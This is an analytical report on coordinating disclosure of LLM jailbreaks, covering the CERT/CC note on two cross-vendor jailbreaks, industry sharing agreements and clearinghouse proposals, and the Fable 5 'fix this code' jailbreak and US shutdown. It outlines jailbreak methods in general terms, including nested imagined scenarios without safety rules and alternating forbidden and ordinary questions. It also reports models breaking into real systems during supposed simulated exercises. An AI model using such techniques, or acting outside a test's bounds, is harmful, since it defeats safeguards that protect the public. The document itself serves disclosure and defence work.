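Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones. A technique that works on Claude may therefore also work on ChatGPT or Gemini. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers who report a flaw tell only one developer, which means attackers can keep using the technique against the others. But if the finder tells every company, many more people will know about the technique and could leak it before anyone has a fix.

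### Two jailbreaks and eight chatbots

CERT/CC handled a case like this in spring 2025. David Kuzsmar had reported a jailbreak called "Inception", in which the user asks a model to imagine a scenario, then a second one inside it where the model has no safety rules. Jacob Liddle had reported another, in which the user asks the model how it should not answer a request, then alternates between forbidden questions and ordinary ones.

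The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) lists eight services affected by the Inception jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second jailbreak affected all of them except Meta AI. Almost identical wording worked on every service. CERT/CC told five companies on 6 March and two more later, then published the note on 25 April. The note describes both techniques in general terms, without full prompts.

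| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | | |

The first five companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days' notice, and X had far less. CERT/CC doesn't explain the later dates. Its staff may have learned only in April that the technique worked on Grok, or they may have had trouble finding a contact at X. The short notice probably did little harm, because CERT/CC rated both jailbreaks low severity on their own. However, it thought their reach across so many services raised the risk.

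DeepSeek replied that its model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the finder's example, so no real information had leaked. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC then marked DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the two jailbreaks, but still listed it among the affected services at the top of the same note. Even with CERT/CC coordinating, the finder and DeepSeek hadn't agreed on what counts as a flaw.

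CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six companies, yet it also wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some companies may have replied privately or fixed the problem without sending anything for publication, so the missing statements are poor evidence that the companies ignored the warning. But customers can't tell from the note which services changed, when they changed, whether anyone tested them afterwards, or whether anyone warned Microsoft.

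The case shows that a coordinator can pass two people's reports to seven companies and publish once for all of them. Without CERT/CC, Kuzsmar and Liddle would have had to find the right channel at each company and fill in a different form for each. The case is weaker evidence about dangerous jailbreaks, because a leak of these two would have done limited damage and CERT/CC could describe them publicly with little risk.

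### Developers telling each other

Developers could also pass reports directly to each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them, and said the company was piloting this with other AI companies. Sharing countermeasures is a good idea, and a company that has already generated training data to block a technique, as Peng and colleagues did, could send the data with the warning.

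The Frontier Model Forum turned a similar idea into an agreement three weeks after CERT/CC's first notices. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary arrangement, open only to member firms, for sharing information about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had already helped alert researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

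The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and finding weaknesses in their own systems.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared collections of jailbreaks under the agreement. In May it credited the sharing with concrete safety improvements. It gave no figures either time, so outsiders can't tell whether members share most of the serious jailbreaks they hear about or only a few. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

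A finder can't rely on the agreement to warn everyone. The developer decides whether to share a report, and the finder may never learn what it decided. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. They consulted companies in mid-2025, soon after the agreement began, so practice may have improved since.

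The six participants also don't include three of the seven companies that CERT/CC contacted in 2025 (X, Mistral AI and DeepSeek). Grok, the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, therefore belongs to a company outside the agreement. The Forum said in its February update that it planned to try sharing with other leading developers. Even with these gaps, sharing by the first developer may be the only way other companies hear about a jailbreak if the finder has signed an NDA that blocks reports to them.

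### A shared place to report

Longpre and Appel would have a new Disclosure Coordination Center, rather than the first developer, decide when to tell other developers. Finders would send the centre a standard report covering the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the flaw, the policies it violates and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. The centre would pass the report to everyone with a part in the fix, including companies that host models or build apps on them, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the waiting period and handle requests for more time. Developers would run bounties for both safety and security problems, which would give finders a reason to report.

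Such a centre needs a way to choose recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a system in which recipients subscribe to tags on reports, an idea from the longer paper behind Longpre and Appel's proposal. Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. Tags work well when the finder knows which models have the flaw, but if someone has tried a new technique only on Claude, Meta would never see the report unless it also subscribed to that type of attack. The centre would have to vet those subscribers carefully, because attackers would sign up too.

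The FLARE-AI reporting form already does part of this job. The finder answers at least six questions and gets a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download the report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of listed developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. If the finder chooses CERT/CC, its staff can contact companies on the finder's behalf, as they did in 2025.

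The finder of a dangerous jailbreak should check the list of recipients before sending anything. When a report names a model, FLARE-AI automatically adds that model's developer, but the finder may still have to think of other companies whose models have the same weakness. FLARE-AI also adds incident databases. Several of these make reports public, and the finder should remove those before sending a working technique.

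It is too early to say whether FLARE-AI leads to more companies being warned. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws the researchers had already found, but left its effect on reporting rates and coordination to later research.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would check finders' identities, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would then give the developers "reasonable time" to fix their models, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how many days. The clearinghouse would also host shared data for training classifiers, pay finders from a fund that developers pay into, and help finders publish once the embargo ended. Its statistics would show how often each model had failed and how long the fixes took.

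The more a clearinghouse does, the more dangerous material it has to hold. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI stores nothing. A body that grades jailbreaks and hosts training data would hold working techniques for several companies' models and sometimes the harmful output. It could limit the damage from a break-in by deleting the output after grading and each technique once no one needs it for a fix.

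### All at once or one at a time

Telling companies one at a time, rather than all together, keeps the number of people who know the technique smaller, but only at first, because every company has to hear about the problem before it can fix its model. Meanwhile, the companies told early know a technique that still works on other companies' models.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose eight companies share a weakness and each needs 14 days to fix it. Each day that one company knows the technique while any of the eight models is still vulnerable counts as one "company-day". A leak would help attackers most on those days.

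| Order of notice | Last model fixed | Company-days |
|---|---|---|
| All eight at once | Day 14 | 112 |
| One company first, the other seven two days later | Day 16 | 114 |
| One company first, the other seven once it has a fix | Day 28 | 126 |
| One company at a time, each after the last has a fix | Day 112 | 504 |

Telling companies one at a time more than quadruples the total number of days they must keep the jailbreak secret, compared with telling them all at once, and leaves the last model vulnerable for 16 weeks. Waiting for the first company to finish its fix before telling the rest adds little to the risk of a leak, but it gives attackers who find the technique independently two more weeks to use it on the other seven models. Giving the first company a two-day head start adds almost nothing to either risk.

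The calculation assumes that all eight companies work at the same speed and are equally likely to leak on any given day, but one careless company could be riskier than the other seven combined. The count would also keep rising if a company never fixed its model, so simultaneous notice still needs a deadline.

A short head start gives the first developer time to confirm the report, so other companies don't waste effort on one that turns out to be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing too much overwhelms recipients with information that has no clear relevance to them. But the finder or coordinator should set the length of the head start in advance. Otherwise, a developer that disputes the severity or responds slowly controls when its competitors find out.

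Other developers don't need to be told about a jailbreak that depends on a quirk of one model, because they have nothing to fix. The finder can check whether it works on other models by trying it with a harmless request that those models also block, but it can be safer to send the technique to their developers and let them test it.

Severity is a better guide to how carefully to send the details than to how many companies to tell. A more dangerous jailbreak would do more harm if it leaked, but attackers could also do more harm with it on a model whose developer hadn't been warned. For a serious jailbreak, the finder could first send every company a short message that gives the severity and asks for a named contact and a secure way to send the rest. If that message leaked, attackers would learn little from it. Companies that reply would then get the technique but not the harmful output, and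 a coordinator could follow up with those that don't.

### Telling a rival

Developers have reasons to dislike these arrangements even if nothing leaks. A report sent to everyone may show each company how badly its competitors' safeguards failed, which a sales team could use. The Frontier Model Forum recognises that companies share less when they fear losing a competitive advantage, being sued or being penalised by a regulator. It limits how recipients can use information, which addresses the first fear, but members have to trust each other to respect those limits.

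A coordinator can reduce the problem by sending each company the technique and only its own model's results. The company can then fix its model without learning how its rivals' models performed. Customers have an interest in the full list of affected services, but they can get it on publication day, as they did from CERT/CC.

Competition law is another worry, because it limits what rivals can agree on or tell each other. The Forum worked with its members' lawyers on legal protections before the members signed the agreement, and says the system complies with antitrust rules. Passing on a jailbreak so that another company can block it seems unlikely to harm competition. The legal risk would grow if the companies also discussed prices or launch dates, or agreed to hold back a product until all of them were ready. A report from the finder or a coordinator carries less of this risk, because no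 company is sharing its own secrets with a rival.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

An early warning is less useful to the developer of an open-weight model, who can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, and its staff could leak the technique as easily as anyone else's. A developer with no hosted service can usually be told after the hosted models have a fix, unless it is about to release a new model. Companies that host the open-weight model for customers should be told earlier, since they can still add safeguards.

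Many open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, also run their own chatbots, which they can fix as quickly as any other company could. With DeepSeek, it is harder to decide whether to trust a developer in a rival country, which might pass the technique to its government. The same concern arose when Intel warned Chinese companies about Meltdown and Spectre before the US government knew. But leaving the company out is also risky, because attackers anywhere can use a chatbot that its developer hasn't fixed.

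CERT/CC told DeepSeek on the same day as Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and DeepSeek is the only company whose statement appears in the note. This supports including foreign developers by default, but the support is weaker when a jailbreak would give a government's hackers a real advantage. In that case, a finder could tell the foreign developer that a serious jailbreak exists and send the technique once the other hosted models have a fix. The delay would need a firm end date, or it would become an excuse never to share the technique.

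### One problem, four announcements

Even when companies learn of an incident privately within days of each other, they may tell the public weeks apart. This happened in summer 2026 after an incident that didn't involve a jailbreak and is comparable only in its timing. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills, had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and models from four companies broke into real systems during what should have been simulated exercises.

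*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, identified three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), and Google learned of its incidents at the end of the month. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, describes Irregular as telling all four companies, but Anthropic's account shows that Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents.

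Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Meta's incident was public by 6 August, when Maundrill (2026) covered it in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. The next day, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients.

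Google confirmed three incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google had thought the incidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

The private warnings took days, but the public statements took seven weeks. The delay misled people about the cause. Constantin points out that what looked like a string of separate breakouts was largely one supplier's mistake. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, staggered announcements could do more direct harm. A company that announces it has blocked a new technique gives attackers a reason to try it on competitors' models, some of which may still be vulnerable.

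CERT/CC avoided this in 2025 by publishing one note on one date. Companies that receive the same jailbreak report should likewise agree on a date before any of them makes a statement. On that date, the coordinator should disclose at least that the jailbreak exists and which models it affects, even if one company prefers to say nothing.

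## What happened when the US government was told about the Fable 5 jailbreak?

In June 2026, the US government learned of a Fable 5 jailbreak within days of the model's launch and forced the model off the market. No US administration had done that to a widely used AI model before. Most people who described these events to reporters did so anonymously, and they disagree about who knew what and who refused to act.

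### From the release to Amazon's call

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says officials explicitly approved the release. The week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The agencies had not yet set up the process for testing them.

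Amazon tested Fable 5 that week. Herrera and Nolan (2026) give the fullest account in *The week that changed AI*, an article in Fortune. They report that Amazon's researchers found and documented a way past the safeguards, and that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, also in Fortune, wrote that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that one source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

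On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak, and that the officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Axios reports that Amazon called officials that night to share a report on the jailbreak, and that at least five other companies, which Axios didn't name, called officials that evening or the next morning.

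Other accounts differ. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes the Financial Times as saying that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday about frontier models in general. A White House official told WIRED that Jassy called Bessent on Friday about Fable 5 specifically. Another WIRED source said Jassy had first tried to call Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who didn't pick up. Jassy may have spoken to officials on both days and discussed both topics. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

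### Friday 12 June

The government and Anthropic also describe the next day differently. The times below are Eastern.

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government calls Anthropic, cites a "national security threat" and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
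| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios; Herrera and Nolan |

Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models, while the Anthropic source mentioned only withdrawal. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the letter, but it relies on Axios, which reports that the deadline was given in the earlier call. If Axios is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. and the government sent the letter almost three hours later.

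Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official told reporters that Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter and realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). The same official said Lutnick had acted at Trump's direction.

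According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters saw the letter and reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Both descriptions can be accurate, since officials can name the users they fear without explaining how the jailbreak would help those users. Export-control experts doubted that the regulations cover models used remotely.

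### Did Anthropic have written evidence?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, complains that the government had given the company "only" verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also says Anthropic had reviewed a report that the company believed was the basis of the order, so Anthropic had something in writing, though apparently not from the government.

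The report probably came from Amazon. If Herrera and Nolan are right, Amazon had notified Anthropic before Jassy spoke to officials. Moussouris's post for Luta Security also implies that Anthropic had the paper before the letter arrived. She writes that the company had shared the paper with her privately, and that nobody expected an export control.

Anthropic's complaint is a fair criticism of how the government behaved. Officials apparently had Amazon's written report from Thursday night, and they could have named it on Friday instead of leaving the company to work out which finding they meant. But Anthropic must have known something about the technique, because by that evening it had already compared the results with those of other models.

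### Did it refuse to act?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar, gave the administration's version on X on Saturday. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to New Kerala (2026), he then wrote, "Dario refused." Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said the administration then issued the export control reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account is second-hand.

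A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that it wouldn't do anything because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company did not refuse to resolve it. Nolan, citing Politico, reports that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

Anthropic didn't withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked. According to its own side, the models stayed online for about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call while its executives argued that other models could do the same things. It is less clear whether Anthropic also refused to fix the jailbreak. The classifier that eventually satisfied the government took more than two weeks of work with officials, so in 90 minutes Anthropic could have put in at most a crude temporary block. If Anthropic offered to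 work on a fix but kept the model running, it and an official who wanted the danger gone that afternoon could honestly disagree about whether it had refused.

### From the shutdown to 1 July

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. A US official later told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. The official said that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged those changes inadequate, and that Anthropic then made more.

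On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under restriction (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials could vet a list of organisations faster than they could become confident that a classifier would withstand jailbreak attempts by the public.

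The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick's letter that day, which Reuters also saw, said Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after almost 19 days offline.

### What did Amazon's report show?

Amazon hasn't published the report. The most detailed public description is by Moussouris, who read it at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An administration source dismissed her to Axios as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly. She is well qualified, but Anthropic chose her and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so her description is an informed opinion rather than an independent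 review.

According to Moussouris, the researchers tested the technique only on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. They found no new vulnerability in real software. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the test scripts the researchers built with the "fix this code" prompt could become proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of an attack.

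Kahn explains that the same process could help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair the code. An attacker could submit someone else's program and locate the weakness by checking which lines the model changed. The attacker would still have to work out how to exploit it and then reach an unpatched system.

Anthropic describes the results slightly differently. It says that Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. The company then gave the exploit task to eight other models:

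- five of its own: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI

All eight produced the same demonstration. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If these results are right, the output in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new, since the models tested included Haiku 4.5, which is small and much older.

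That weekend, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals made a similar argument. They wrote that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories know what other models can do. But Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues across the industry hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so the letter adds little evidence about the jailbreak itself.

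The administration saw the jailbreak as a failure of the barrier between the public and Mythos 5's abilities. Sacks wrote that the trusted partner and the government both disagreed with Anthropic's claim that it wasn't serious, and that he couldn't understand how Anthropic could say this of a jailbreak that let people operate a "cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, the jailbreak's seriousness depends on whether the prompt would also get Fable 5 to do things that weaker models can't, so it proves little that weaker models can fix the same simple code.

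thezvi considers this argument using the image of a bear that has left its cage and only eaten two flowers. He thinks that no bear escaped in this case, but he proposes an experiment that could settle it. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it through Fable 5 using the "fix this code" method, and others would try with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did better, the jailbreak would have a real capability gain.

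Anthropic's published test doesn't answer that question, because it used the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which were easy. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government hasn't published evidence for its view. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, but didn't say what the tests found or whether they came before the letter. If officials first heard on Thursday, they had about a day to run tests before the letter.

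### How good was the repair?

In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms, which supports Moussouris's warning about harm to defenders, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. But her claim that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour seems too strong if the classifier works as well outside those tests.

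When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so the fix probably does little to keep this output from an attacker. The fix is useful mainly if the same prompt would have led Fable 5 to produce something more dangerous on harder code, and the two sides never settled whether it would have.

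Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's claim that CAISI found Anthropic's early changes inadequate. Both could be true, since testers can consider the safeguards strong overall and still want a better block for one technique. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's praise, though, and the criticism comes only from an unnamed official.

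### The case for acting quickly

The administration had good reasons to take the warning seriously. Anthropic had spent months telling governments that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the same model, and its safeguards made it safe to sell to the public. The Center for AI Safety argues that if people could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 could pose risks as large as those that prompt governments to intervene with other technologies.

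The warning also came from a credible source. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had its own security researchers. Other companies were calling too. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that a second researcher had claimed a jailbreak within days of the launch, and that officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could break the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

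Officials couldn't know on Friday what the technique could unlock. If it was harmless, users of the hosted model would lose some days of work during a shutdown, and Anthropic could switch it back on. If it did unlock Mythos's abilities, every hour online might let attackers find flaws that they could use long afterwards. A short pause is therefore a reasonable precaution. thezvi thinks the jailbreak claim was nonsense, but argues that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down while it made its case.

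A report of suspected Chinese access might have strengthened the argument for acting quickly. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan described this as a suspicion that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, which would have meant attackers were already exploiting it, but Albergotti didn't report that. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and thezvi cites The Verge, which traced the concern to an earlier incident.

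These reasons support a pause better than they support Lutnick's order, which also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic gave that model only to trusted partners and had deliberately left off many of the safeguards the jailbreak was meant to defeat. The partners were using it to find and repair flaws in important software, and they lost access for two weeks. Officials had separate worries about who those partners were. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved, and that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. But a dispute about the partner list was a reason to review the list, and fixing a jailbreak in Fable 5 wouldn't resolve it.

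The order also set no review date and no test that Anthropic had to pass. A precaution against an unverified threat is easier to justify if it expires after a few days unless someone confirms the threat.

### Two days and no agreed test

If Herrera and Nolan are right, Amazon told Anthropic first and the government second, which is the usual order in software security, but the gap was unusually short. The model came out on Tuesday and Jassy spoke to officials on Thursday, so Anthropic had at most about two days to reproduce the finding, judge it and respond. Project Zero gives a vendor seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw.

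A longer interval might have let Anthropic bring test results and a temporary block to the first call. It might also have let Amazon and Anthropic agree on what the report showed before either spoke to officials. Instead, a chief executive relayed a technical finding to the Treasury Secretary, and Amodei then argued about its severity with people who may not have had the details. thezvi compares this to a game of telephone.

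Time alone wouldn't have settled the argument, though. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what Amazon had obtained with it, while the administration judged it by what the model could do without its safeguards. They had no common standard for choosing between these measures, and Anthropic only later drafted a severity scale with Amazon and others. They also hadn't agreed on who would run the deciding experiment. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but according to published accounts, CAISI and the NSA assessed Anthropic's fixes for this jailbreak only after the models had gone offline.

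On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical evaluations supported the order and whether the government had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem. If officials and Anthropic had been able to answer those questions together on Friday afternoon, they could still have chosen a temporary shutdown, but they would have known what to test before ending it.

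## When should a government be told, and which office?

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the Treasury Secretary within days of the model's release, and the government hasn't said whether its own staff tested the jailbreak before acting on the warning. That is a reason to tell officials later, but a government that hasn't been told can't warn a hospital or press a developer that denies the problem. The effect of telling the government depends largely on which officials are told and how much they learn.

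### What an early warning is good for

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), published two years before Fable 5, makes the fullest case for early notice. It proposes a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, based loosely on how people disclose software flaws. A dual-use capability is one that can serve both attack and defence, such as finding weaknesses in software. Whoever discovers one would send the evidence to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger, so that they have as much time as possible before the public finds out.

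The proposal is about capabilities, not jailbreaks, but a jailbreak changes who can use a capability. A developer may already have told the government that its model can break into networks and that its safeguards keep the public from using this ability. A serious jailbreak makes the claim about safeguards false, and defenders may have relied on that claim in their plans.

In one worked example, a developer finds a cyberattack capability in a model before releasing it, and the government and developers use that capability to strengthen critical infrastructure. A jailbreak is usually found after the model's release, so defenders have less time, but they can still strengthen infrastructure in the same way.

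Governments also know things that developers don't, such as what foreign hackers intend and which industries criminal gangs are targeting (Cybersecurity Dive, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). If a jailbreak helps people attack water-treatment systems, an intelligence agency may know that somebody is already trying to attack them, while the developer would see only a few odd conversations in its logs.

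A government can also make a developer act, though the US has improvised this power. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that its section on new models authorises no compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary instead used export-control law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Export controls restrict who may use a model but don't specify how to repair it, so they are a blunt way to deal with a weak classifier.

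### Reasons to hold back

Officials who hear an alarming claim that nobody has tested may order a shutdown to be safe. A developer can often reproduce a technique within hours, so waiting a day for its answer does little harm unless attackers are already using the jailbreak or the developer doesn't reply.

Involving the government can also discourage people from reporting at all. O'Brien and colleagues found that several kinds of finder have reasons not to tell a government. A developer may expect a regulator to use the report against it. An outside researcher may worry about prosecution, and the June order directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Someone who tried a jailbreak's output only on their own machines should have little to fear, but may need a lawyer to be sure.

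The White House seems to have recognized that liability can discourage developers from reporting. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, says the administration's AI task force is urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. Outsiders who find jailbreaks would still need their own protection.

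O'Brien and colleagues warn that if the rules are vague, fear of blame may also lead companies to report everything and swamp the people who read the reports. They compare this to the US tip line for child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing its reports.

The remaining dangers, leaks and offensive use, come mainly from sharing the technique, which only the office that will test it needs.

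### Testers and ministers

A technical body can find out whether a report is true but usually can't order anyone to do anything. A minister can give orders but usually can't find out whether the report is true. In June the report went to ministers first, and they had to choose between two companies' opinions of it.

CAISI is the natural first contact in the US. According to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, written in June 2026, CAISI holds voluntary testing agreements with the leading developers and has a mandate to evaluate cyber and biological capabilities. It also leads a task force, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. A single report to CAISI could therefore reach experts in both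 pathogens and computer networks.

But a finder who tells CAISI should assume that the White House may hear too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June restrictions. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

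The UK AISI does similar work within a government department. It has no power to take a model off the market, which is an advantage for a finder who mainly wants a competent second opinion.

| Office | What it can do about a jailbreak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Reproduce it and test it on other companies' models | No permanent leader; close to the White House |
| UK AISI | The same | Can't compel a developer to act |
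| NSA | Test it and compare it with what foreign hackers are doing | Its director also runs US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Warn and help likely targets | Has lost about a third of its staff |
| US Treasury | Warn banks | Little experience of handling flaws |
| US Commerce Secretary | Restrict the model | May act before anyone has tested the report |
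| EU AI Office | Demand information, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model | Covers only the EU market |

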